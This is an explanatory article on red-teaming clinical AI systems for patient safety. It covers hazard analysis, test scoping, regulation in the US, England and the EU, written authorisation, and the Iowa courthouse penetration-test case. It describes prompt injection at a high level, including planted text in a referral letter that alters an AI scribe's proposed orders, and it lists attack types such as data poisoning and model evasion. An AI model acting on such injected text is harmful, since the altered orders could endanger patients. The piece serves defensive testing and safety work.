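# Red-Teaming Clinical AI for Patient Safety: Scope, Written Authorisation and Disclosure

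## What it means to red-team a clinical AI system

Red-teaming a clinical AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail, under agreed rules, to find and fix its weaknesses before they hurt a patient. A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to inform, document or carry out patient care, together with the records, tools and people connected to it. The definition includes these connections because a tester who reads only the model's answers will not learn what a busy nurse, or an automatic link to a pharmacy, does with them.

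The term "red team" comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which the enemy team was red and the home team blue. Security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins at buildings and computer networks, and AI developers took it from them, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Its meaning became looser as it spread. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* notes that many people in AI use it for a group of testers who try to get unwanted output from a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is broader. It covers any organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help.

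A clinical red team looks for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to patient harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes a hazard from risk, which combines the hazard's probability and severity. A wrong dose in a draft note is a hazard, but it harms no one until someone gives or takes the drug. Detection and control can keep the hazard from leading to harm. Detection means that software or a person notices an unsafe output or a misuse attempt. An alert that a doctor can click past provides only detection. A control prevents an unsafe output from becoming an unsafe action, or limits the damage, for example by blocking an order until a pharmacist approves it.

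### Five kinds of clinical AI

How far a wrong output has to travel before it hurts someone depends on what the system does.

Image readers inside medical devices are the most familiar kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,400 AI devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. One is Transpara, which marks suspicious regions on mammograms and gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk and 10 means elevated risk, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, the software sent examinations with low and intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. If a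 cancer gets a falsely low score, only one radiologist therefore reads the examination. If that radiologist also misses the cancer, the woman receives a clear result, and the error may not be found until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

Decision support depends on clinicians' attention. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed warning can delay treatment. Too many false warnings do harm more slowly, because staff stop paying attention to them. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside audits of this model found large numbers of false alarms.

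An AI scribe, such as Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, so catching errors depends on how carefully she reads. Once she has signed, the next doctor takes the note as fact, and so may any other software that reads the record. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) write that the same language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

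A patient chatbot usually answers with no clinician involved. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) give ChatGPT Health as an example in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. False reassurance can keep someone with chest pain at home, and no record of the mistake reaches a hospital. The patient's wording also affects the answer. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found in *Green Shielding* that rewriting patients' questions in neutral clinical language made models' lists of possible diagnoses more plausible but less likely to include the dangerous ones.

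An agent also acts through other systems. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then send the renewal to a local pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase, but the company expects to move to fully automated renewals. Renewals would then go through without a practitioner's approval, leaving only the pharmacist and the patient to catch an error. The error may not be obvious. For example, a renewal for a blood thinner can match the old prescription exactly and still be dangerous because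 the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

### Four kinds of test

Because of these differences, Microsoft's testers choose their targets by starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the weakness that could cause it. The differences also mean that no single test is enough. People use "red-teaming" for at least two activities, and often confuse both with benchmarks and penetration tests.

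A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or a marking scheme. MedQA, for example, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models. Pan and colleagues argue against relying on them for safety because real patients revise their story halfway through, models change within weeks, and developers train towards well-known tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of.

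*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives a typical definition of red-teaming: systematic stress-testing with challenging, safety-relevant prompts before real-world use. The choice of testers matters as much as the prompts, because deciding whether a reply is inappropriate takes clinical judgement. For this reason, Trabilsy and colleagues object to general frameworks that require too much technical expertise for clinicians to take part. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried clinical cases on several models and sorted the inappropriate replies under safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the replies again. Testers do not always have to act as attackers, and Microsoft's team also imitates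 ordinary users who cause a failure by accident.

A security red-team stages a realistic attack to learn whether an organisation can detect it and respond. If the testers reach patient records and nobody notices, the failure to detect them is itself a finding. A penetration test is a narrower exercise, an authorised attempt to breach a computer system's security, usually by looking for weaknesses that someone could combine to gain more access. It can succeed without any defender taking part. It can do real damage because such tests often involve "real attacks on real systems and data" (NIST, *penetration testing*).

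| Test | Who does it | What counts as a finding | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Developers and academic groups | A low score on fixed questions | Nothing in the clinic, if it runs on the model alone |
| Clinical safety red-team | Clinicians working with technical staff | A reply or action that a clinician judges unsafe or inappropriate | Little on a separate copy; on a live system, a made-up patient can enter a real queue or record |
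| Security red-team | Security specialists, from inside or outside | A route to protected data or actions, and any failure to notice or respond | Live services, real data, and the time of staff who respond |
| Penetration test | Authorised security assessors | A weakness, or a chain of them, that gives unauthorised access | The systems and data under test |

Some critics think AI developers should not have borrowed the term "red-teaming" from security. Khlaaf argues that probing a language model for harmful output is closer to boundary or stress testing, and that the security term can give buyers a false sense of assurance. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object instead, in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, that the hunt for flaws in individual models has crowded out the wider critical thinking red-teaming was meant for. Developers are unlikely to drop the term now, so a hospital that reads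 "red-teamed" in a sales document should ask who tested what, and whether they tried ordinary questions, deliberate attacks or both.

### Why safety testing and security testing both matter

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. The two distinctions mostly agree, but Khlaaf's has an advantage for hospitals. She treats a security threat as a possible kind of hazard, so one list of possible harms can cover both accidents and attacks.

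Suppose a patient takes 5 milligrams of a medicine and the draft note lists 50. The model may have misread an old entry while answering a clinician's ordinary question, or someone may have tampered with the record. The cause may also be prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its operator. The danger to the patient is the same in each case, and a pharmacist who checks the dose might catch the error whatever its cause.

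But the tests that would have found the cause are different for a slip and for tampering. Lin and colleagues explain why with an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents, so that the receiver can detect changes caused by noise on the line. This doesn't protect against a person who alters the message and computes a new checksum. Protecting against that requires cryptography, with a secret key the intruder lacks. Similarly, a rule that rejects doses outside the usual range is good at catching slips, but to guard against tampering, a hospital also has to know who entered the number and whether anyone has changed it since.

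Failure rates mislead in a similar way. A clinical team might find that ordinary questions produce a dangerous dose once in ten thousand tries, and a hospital might reasonably accept that if a pharmacist checks every order. But that rate applies only when questions arrive the way patients and clinicians normally ask them. An attacker who has found the one input that fails can use it every time. A system that nobody can break into may also regularly give bad advice to honest users. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy drew this distinction when it reported vulnerabilities under "adversarial usage" alongside limited likelihood of harm to "typical users".

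Improving security can also reduce safety, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on harmless inputs, and that openness which helps people find safety faults may also show attackers where to look for weaknesses. So a hospital that installs a security fix has reason to rerun the clinical tests, even if the fix had nothing to do with medicine.

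### The people involved

The developer builds the clinical product and can change how it behaves. The model provider supplies the underlying model. If the provider is a separate company, the developer cannot repair a fault in the model itself. Sometimes one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. The hospital connects the product to its records and decides which staff check the output, so it knows things about the workflow that neither company does. It can also usually switch the product off.

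Authority over clinical AI is divided among regulators whose roles do not fit together well. In the United States, the FDA traditionally oversees medical technology and the states oversee medical professionals, but an AI agent that prescribes resembles both. Utah's AI office could waive state laws for the renewal pilot, yet the head of the state's medical licensing board told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news.

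Independent researchers work for none of these organisations, so they have less reason to protect a product's reputation, but they usually have less access to the product. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports that people outside the organisation that made the model have done little red-teaming in healthcare. Finally, patients bear the harm if nobody finds a flaw or if a careless test goes wrong, and they rarely have a say in either.

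### When is it a test, and when is it an attack?

With so many parties involved, it is often hard to tell whether someone who makes a clinical AI system fail has helped. A tester and a criminal can type the same words into the same chatbot and get the same dangerous answer, and NIST notes that penetration testers often use the tools and techniques of actual attackers. The technique alone is therefore weak evidence. The judgement also depends on whether the person had permission, what their purpose was, how much care they took, and what they did with the result.

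The clearest form of permission is written authorisation, a document signed by someone with the power to permit the test. It normally comes with a scope, which lists the systems, methods, data and dates that the test may and may not include. Rules of engagement set out the agreed conduct, including forbidden actions and whom to call. But a hospital may have the right to authorise testing on its own network and not on the model provider's servers, even though a single question to the system passes through both.

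People define good-faith research by its purpose. It is testing done solely to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from specified legal or account penalties. But nobody can observe a researcher's motives directly, and a researcher may want safer prescriptions and also a publication or a fee.

Testers can protect patients by working in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept separate from live care, where a failure during a test won't affect a patient. They can also set stop conditions, which are events that require them to halt at once, such as the appearance of a real patient's name. Neither precaution is much help to an outsider who can only reach the public version of a chatbot.

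Coordinated disclosure of a red-team finding means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. Publication may warn hospitals that use the same product, but it may also reveal attack instructions, the details that would let a reader repeat a harmful manipulation. Deciding whether to publish is harder when the vendor never answers the private report.

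The four can conflict. A contractor with signed authorisation might copy real patient records to a personal laptop for convenience. A pharmacist with no authorisation might test a public chatbot with an invented patient, receive a lethal dose recommendation, stop there and tell the company privately. Most people would be more comfortable with the pharmacist, even though she had no authorisation. How much that should count against her depends partly on the law and partly on what the company has promised. The contractor's case depends on the more basic question of whether anyone wrote down what he was allowed to access.

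## Setting the scope of a test

A test's scope limits which faults testers can find as well as which systems they may examine. If a hospital's scope covers only the language model, testers will miss faults in the screen where doctors order drugs. It is safer to start from possible harm to patients and work backwards, as Microsoft's testers do.

Makers of health software already have a method for this, called hazard analysis. They describe how care should go, list the hazards, rate each one, look for its causes and decide what to do about it. England has two standards for this work. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026).

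NHS England explains that DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The central document is the hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, ratings and controls. The manufacturer then uses the log to argue, in a safety case report, that the product is safe enough to use. Shahidipour (2026) writes in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that hospitals can ask the manufacturer for this report but must still assess their local risks themselves. The manufacturer cannot know, for instance, that a particular clinic has no pharmacist on Friday afternoons.

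A hazard log is a good place for a red team to start, though neither standard was written for red teams. Nearly every entry contains a claim that some control works, which testers can try to disprove.

### From the clinic to a list of hazards

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce an AI scribe in its rheumatology clinic. The product drafts the note and also proposes medication orders. A planning group made up of a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, the hospital's clinical safety officer and an engineer from the supplier starts by writing down what happens at each visit:

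1. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
2. The scribe fetches the patient's medicines, allergies and recent letters from the hospital record.
3. A language model, which runs on another company's servers, writes a draft note and a list of proposed orders.
4. The doctor edits and signs the note, and accepts or rejects each order.
5. The ordering system compares accepted orders with the allergy list and the usual dose limits, and a pharmacist reviews them.
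6. The patient takes the drug. The signed note joins the record that the scribe will fetch at the next visit.

The group then asks what could be wrong at the end of each step and how that could hurt somebody. Four example answers follow.

People with rheumatoid arthritis often take a low dose of methotrexate once a week. Taking the same dose every day can kill them. If the scribe proposes a daily order, the dose limit in step 5 may not catch it, because each dose is normal and only the frequency is wrong.

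A patient mentions in passing that penicillin once made her throat swell. The scribe puts this in the text of the note but not in the allergy list. The ordering system checks only the list, so it raises no alert when another doctor later orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

A doctor who is running late opens the next patient's record while the scribe is still working on the last consultation. The draft and its proposed orders are saved to the wrong record.

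Finally, the scribe reads letters from outside the hospital. Someone could add a prompt injection to a referral letter, meaning text that changes what the model proposes.

All four entries describe a system state that a tester can look for. "The model hallucinates" would be a poor entry because some invented details may be harmless and others lethal, and a tester wouldn't know which to look for.

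### Rating severity and likelihood

The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* rates severity by how badly patients are hurt and how many are hurt. The deaths of several patients are "catastrophic", the top class. One death is "major" and, lower down, a severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is "considerable".

Counting the patients at risk matters more when software makes an error than when a person does. A doctor who writes "daily" for "weekly" usually endangers one patient, but an AI scribe with a systematic fault may repeat the error for every patient in the clinic who takes methotrexate. The FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), similarly asks them to describe how their system would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a network at the same time. The methotrexate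 error is therefore major if it is occasional and catastrophic if it is systematic, and the group won't know which until someone has tested.

The NHS rates likelihood in five steps, from "very low" to "very high". A hazard of "low" likelihood "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not". Such words can hide the effect of volume. Most people would call an error in one draft out of 10,000 unlikely, but it will occur about every ten days if the scribe is later used across the hospital and drafts 1,000 notes a day.

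Before testing, the likelihood rating is also mostly a guess. If the group uses it to decide which hazards to leave out, the group may never learn that the guess was wrong. It is better to choose which hazards to test by severity and use likelihood to plan how many attempts the testers need. In this clinic, the group also listed the risk that a draft omits a patient's complaint of nausea, but put that hazard off to a second round because it judged the likely harm to be minor.

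The group cannot estimate likelihood for the referral letter. The FDA tells manufacturers that they cannot work out the chance of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling, and should instead rate exploitability, which is how easily someone could use the weakness. For the letter, the group would ask who can get a document into the record, how much they would need to know about the scribe, and whether the trick would work every time. The FDA also warns that exploitability tends to rise as a product ages, so a weakness that a penetration tester can exploit today will probably be easier for attackers to exploit in a few years.

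For this reason the FDA recommends separate safety and security risk assessments. A hospital can still keep a single list of harms, as Khlaaf's approach allows, and rate the accidents on it by likelihood and the attacks by exploitability.

### Finding the component and choosing the test

The next step is to trace each hazard to the parts of the system that could cause it. A daily methotrexate order could have several causes. Speech recognition may have transcribed "weekly" as "daily". The model may have copied the frequency of folic acid, which many of these patients also take. Or the scribe may have left the frequency blank, and the ordering screen filled in "daily" by default. Testing the model alone would miss the last cause, because the ordering screen, not the AI, adds the wrong frequency. The FDA's definition of a medical device system is wide enough to include such causes, because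 it covers the hospital networks and other systems to which the device connects.

For each suspected component, the group looks for the simplest test that could reveal the fault. Someone can check the ordering screen in five minutes by leaving the field blank. Actors can test speech recognition by reading scripted consultations in a quiet room and then in a noisy one. Testing the model takes longer because the same transcript may produce a different draft on the next attempt or with a different medicine list. After these tests, the group still needs to run some tests of the whole pathway, in case two small faults combine.

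The security tests also need a scope based on how the system could be attacked. In June 2026, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between US health agencies and the device industry, published *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing*. It describes scoping as defining attack surfaces, system boundaries and relevant threat scenarios. The attack surface consists of the places where an outsider could put something into the system or get something out. For the scribe, these include the microphone, incoming letters, staff logins and the connection to the model provider. The boundary is where the testers stop, for example at a staging copy of the ordering system. A threat scenario describes who might attack and why, such as a patient who wants opioids or a gang that wants records to sell.

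MDIC's approach starts from where an attacker could get in, while hazard analysis starts from how a patient could get hurt. A group that uses only the hazard list may miss an entry point that its clinicians haven't heard of. Security testers who consider only entry points may give the hospital a long list of weaknesses without indicating which could kill someone. The group should do both and compare the results. If an entry point leads to no hazard on the list, either it matters less than it seemed or the list is incomplete.

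For the four example hazards, the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Suspected component | Test | Left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly methotrexate becomes a daily order | Major; catastrophic if the fault is systematic | Speech recognition, the model, or the ordering screen's default | Actors play invented patients, and testers follow each order into a staging copy of the ordering system | Other weekly drugs, for lack of time; the group will add them if methotrexate fails |
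| A spoken penicillin allergy never reaches the allergy list | Major | The link between the note and the allergy list | Invented patients mention an allergy in passing; testers then order a related drug and look for an alert | Consultations through an interpreter, which the supplier does not yet support |
| A draft and its orders land in the wrong patient's record | Major | The link between the recording and the open record | Staff switch between two invented patients at different moments during drafting | Network failures during the switch, because the IT department tests those separately |
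| Text in an outside letter changes the proposed orders | Major; catastrophic if such letters reach many records | Document retrieval, and the scribe's power to propose orders | Security testers add harmless marked text to an invented patient's letter and compare the proposals | The model provider's servers, because the hospital cannot authorise tests there |

### Recording what is left out

People neglect the last column of the table most often, though every test leaves something out. A reader who sees only the tests may assume they covered everything.

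A good exclusion comes with a reason and a plan for what the hospital will do instead. If nobody has tested the scribe with interpreters, doctors should switch it off when an interpreter is in the room. If the hospital can't test the provider's servers, it can ask for the provider's own test report and, if the provider refuses, reconsider letting the scribe propose orders. Whoever signs the scope should see these consequences before signing.

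The FDA advises manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an adversary can alter, block or repeat the data passing over them. "Attackers can't reach our internal network" is therefore a weaker reason for leaving an attack out of scope than it sounds. So is "It's unlikely", unless someone can say how they know.

Exclusions can also move risk from one organisation to another. If the supplier tests the scribe without an ordering system, the hospital takes on the risk that the two don't work safely together. The FDA's guidance calls this risk transfer and allows it only when the manufacturer has assessed the risk and told users about it. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also consider whether users can manage the risk. A large teaching hospital may be able to test the connection itself, but a small practice with no technical staff probably can't, even if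 the supplier describes the risk in its manual.

### What regulators expect

#### The United States

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. It covers any medical device that contains software, even one with no network connection, and recommends four main types of testing:

- Tests of security requirements show that each safeguard in the design exists and works.
- Threat mitigation tests show that the safeguards hold against the attacks in the threat model, the manufacturer's analysis of how someone might attack the system and what would stop them.
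- Vulnerability testing looks for weaknesses in several ways. One is fuzz testing, in which software feeds the product large amounts of malformed input. Another is to look for chains of small weaknesses that become serious together. In the scribe's case, outside letters that enter the record unread might combine with order boxes that come ready ticked.
- Penetration testers try to find weaknesses and exploit them.

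The FDA also wants testing to continue after release, at intervals that suit the risk, and gives once a year as an example.

A penetration test report should state the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods and the findings. Readers need these details to judge a test that found nothing. Such a result is weak evidence of security if colleagues of the product's designers tested for two days, but much better evidence if outside specialists tested for six weeks and the scope included the parts that matter. If a third party did the test, the FDA wants the original report rather than the manufacturer's summary. It also asks manufacturers to justify any decision not to fix a finding. If they delay a fix, they should say when it will come and whether devices already in use will receive it. Hospitals could reasonably ask their suppliers for the same information.

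The guidance states that it is not binding and that "should" means a recommendation. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance requires no specific technical measures and that the February revision mainly aligned it with a new regulation on quality systems.

That regulation is binding. It requires manufacturers to have procedures for verifying and validating their designs, but doesn't specify whether these include a penetration test. Section 524B of the federal device law is also binding for devices that can connect to the internet. It took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Manufacturers of these devices must supply a list of the software components and maintain processes for handling reported flaws and providing reasonable assurance of security. A manufacturer could lawfully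 skip the penetration test and demonstrate security another way. Few are likely to try, since MDIC warns that the FDA may delay or reject applications that don't address cybersecurity adequately. MDIC's own document has even less force. FDA staff helped develop it, but it carries a disclaimer that it is neither FDA guidance nor a legal requirement.

For threats specific to AI, the main FDA text is a draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices. It was still a draft when the law firm Hogan Lovells discussed it in 2026. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats that it names:

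- data poisoning, in which someone plants false or altered data for the model to learn from;
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker works out details of the model or copies it;
- model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive the model;
- data leakage;
- overfitting, in which a model has learned its training examples too closely to cope well with new ones;
- bias that someone introduces by manipulating the training data or by other means;
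- performance drift, in which a manipulated change in the data makes the model less accurate.

The list seems to suit an image-reading AI better than an AI scribe. It doesn't name prompt injection, although an altered referral letter is close to model evasion. A hospital that copied the list into its scope without considering its own product could spend weeks testing for model theft, which harms the supplier, and never test altered letters.

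Although it is still a draft, the document appears to be changing what reviewers ask. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI-specific security, including questions about products whose only connection is a USB port. It links the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report from the standards body AAMI that describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices.

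Software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device falls outside both the guidance and section 524B. A scribe that only writes notes is arguably outside. The case is weaker for one that proposes drugs for a particular patient, though US law also exempts some decision support software if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. A supplier might argue that the ordering half of its product is a device and the note-writing half is not. Testing only the ordering half would still be a mistake because, as the FDA points out, an attacker could use a function that is not a device to interfere with one that is.

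#### England

Software that isn't a medical device is still likely to fall under the DCB standards, according to IPEM (2024), the UK's professional body for medical physicists and clinical engineers. The scribe's supplier would therefore need a hazard log for England even if it had successfully argued that its product was not a device.

The legal force of the standards is less clear than official pages suggest. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required", but NHS England's supporting text for the 2026 review says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This generally means that a body must take a standard into account and needs a good reason to depart from it. Parliament has since allowed for stronger duties. A change that took effect in July 2025 replaced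 "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 made it possible to extend the duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions, but the older wording still applies to the 2018 versions.

A consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England acknowledges that the current versions do not adequately cover AI or ambient voice technology, which includes scribes. Its 2025 focus groups also found the arrangements for checking compliance insufficient. A supplier can therefore complete the required paperwork without having considered a doctored letter or a model that changes every month. For now, a hospital that wants those hazards in the log will have to ask for them to be included.

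#### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, and security includes resisting outsiders who try to change what the system does. A supplier would find it hard to show either without testing, though the article doesn't require red-teaming.

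These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. Software that triages emergency patients is on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date can apply to it. Most AI in medical devices has until 2028.

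Whether a scribe counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. The omnibus may also have taken some simpler products out of the high-risk class. According to a Mondaq analysis of the provisional deal, AI that only assists users or improves performance would not automatically be high-risk, which could help clinical workflow tools whose failure endangers nobody. A scribe that can propose daily methotrexate probably would not qualify, because that error could endanger a patient. The rules may change again before 2028, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move the AI requirements for devices into the medical device regulations.

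### How a scope fails

A hospital can follow all of this advice and still learn little if the testers examine a different system from the one used with patients.

This most commonly happens through an update. For example, testers examine the scribe in March, the supplier changes the model in April, and the clinic goes live in May with the March report on file. Nobody has lied, and the product may even have the same name and version number, because a model provider can change what runs on its servers without any change to the scribe's own software. NHS England observes that developers now release small changes continuously instead of delivering a finished system in one go. Pan and colleagues noted that models change within weeks, so the yearly test that the FDA gives as an example could be out of date for most of the year.

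The scope has to record the version number because it is not a separate item among the FDA's five elements of a penetration test report. For a scribe, the entry should identify the model, the supplier's standing instructions to it, the records it can read and the actions it can take. It should also list the changes that call for a new test, such as a new model or permission to read another kind of document. After each small update, the hospital can rerun only the tests for its most severe hazards, such as the methotrexate scripts, because repeating every test would be excessive.

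Testing the model without its tools and records is a more serious failure, because repeating the test cannot make up for it. Suppose the supplier gives the model a thousand tidy transcripts and checks the drafts. This might catch a methotrexate error that comes from the model, but not one that comes from the ordering screen or an old entry in the patient's medicine list. It could show that the model wrote down the penicillin allergy, but this would be falsely reassuring, because the danger is that the allergy never reaches the list. The other two hazards in the table could not appear, because the test includes no record in which to misfile the draft and no letter to read.

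The supplier could still truthfully report a thousand cases and a very low error rate. To see the problem, a hospital has to compare the supplier's scope with its own description of the pathway and mark the steps that the test included. In this example the supplier tested step 3, but three of the four hazards depend entirely on connections between the model and something else.

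## Written authorisation

The rheumatology group has decided which of the scribe's hazards to test, but before starting, testers need written authorisation that is specific, dated and signed by someone with the power to permit the test. The systems belong to several organisations, and the doctor who most wants the test may not control any of them.

Spoken permission is a poor substitute for written authorisation because people remember it differently, and the person who gave it may be unreachable when a security guard wants to check. Vague permission is little better, since a doctor may take "you can test the scribe" to mean reading some drafts, while a security tester may take it to include the servers. Without dates, nobody can tell whether someone still testing has permission or is intruding. The signer's power to grant permission is the hardest of these to check, and a dispute about it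 led to two testers being jailed in Iowa.

### The Iowa courthouse case

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. Two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse after midnight on 11 September and waited for the police. According to the testers' court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), deputies read their signed letter of authorisation, phoned one of the officials who had signed it and told the two men they could leave. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and told them, "You realize this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property." Within ten minutes they were under arrest. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and a magistrate who didn't know that the state had hired them raised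 each man's bond from $5,000 to $50,000.

The testers had a signed letter, and their rules of engagement named the building. But the county also had offices there and the sheriff provided its security, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted only he could authorise such a test. A law firm that the courts hired to investigate could not fully settle who had authority. The Associated Press (2019) reported the firm's finding that the courts seemed to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but that this might not extend beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. To reach those rooms, a tester would almost certainly have to cross corridors that the courts' authority might not cover.

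The paperwork was also unclear about what the testers could do. By their account, the rules allowed physical tests "during the day and evening", which meant 6 pm to 6 am Mountain Time, although Iowa keeps Central Time. Court officials told state senators that testing outside 6 am to 6 pm needed their approval and that they knew of no request for it. The contract allowed lockpicking but, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), forbade forcing doors open or subverting alarms. KGLO's *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins* reports that Coalfire said the two sides had interpreted the scope differently.

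Some of this was avoidable. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency records that Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract from documents used in 2015, and that no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. Coalfire had learned in 2015 that the courts did not control the courthouses, but it may not have heard this again in 2019.

The county attorney reduced the burglary charges to trespass in October 2019, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020. Meanwhile, Iowa's chief justice banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them after hours, and required a lawyer to review every testing contract. *Iowa Senate acts on courthouse jurisdiction* (Boshart, 2020) reports that the state senate then voted 45–1 for a bill to put counties clearly in charge of their courthouses.

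DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation. The suit ended on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, when the defendants agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to drop it, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The two men write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The settlement supports their view that the arrest was wrong, but defendants also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and the terms Diaz describes don't establish who could permit a test of the building.

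### The chain of consent

A hospital AI product usually relies on systems owned by several organisations. Suppose an actor playing a patient tells the rheumatologist that she takes methotrexate once a week. The hospital's microphone picks this up, and the supplier's software, which runs on a cloud provider's computers, transcribes it. The software fetches her invented medicine list from a record system hosted by a fourth organisation, then sends everything to a fifth, the model provider.

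Contracts differ, but the division of authority might look like this:

| Party | What it can permit | What needs someone else's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Use of its clinic, its staff's time and its own accounts | Attacks on software or servers that other companies run |
| Scribe supplier | Attempts to make its software fail, and access to a test copy | Entry to the hospital's records, or attacks on the cloud or the model provider |
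| Record-system host | Use of a staging copy of the record and ordering systems | Access to the records of this hospital or any other |
| Cloud provider | Security tests of the computers that the supplier rents | Tests of the supplier's software, or of other customers' data |
| Model provider | Hostile questions to the model through the supplier's account | Tests of the scribe's links to the record |

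Consent from one party does not bind the others, because nobody can give away a right they don't have. The hospital cannot authorise access to the model provider's servers, and may not have a contract with the provider. Similarly, the Iowa courts could not settle by letter who controlled the county's corridors.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) states that if part of an organisation's network sits on a third party's, the third party must usually consent to the test in writing too. It describes systems shared by several organisations as a similar case, and most cloud services would fall into this group. It also warns that a test may look malicious to a network provider's security staff and may break the provider's policies.

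A test could disrupt the care of real patients even if it uses an invented one. If the model provider notices hundreds of manipulative questions and suspends the supplier's account, every hospital that uses the scribe may lose it in the middle of a working day.

The supplier is usually in the best position to collect consent from the cloud and model providers because it is their customer. It could do this once for every organisation it serves, which would help small practices without lawyers. The hospital should ask to see the actual consent, since the supplier's statement that "our provider is fine with it" is only its opinion. A large cloud company probably won't sign one clinic's form, but it may publish rules under which customers can test. If so, the testers should keep a dated copy and follow the rules. Inviting the general public to test raises separate legal questions.

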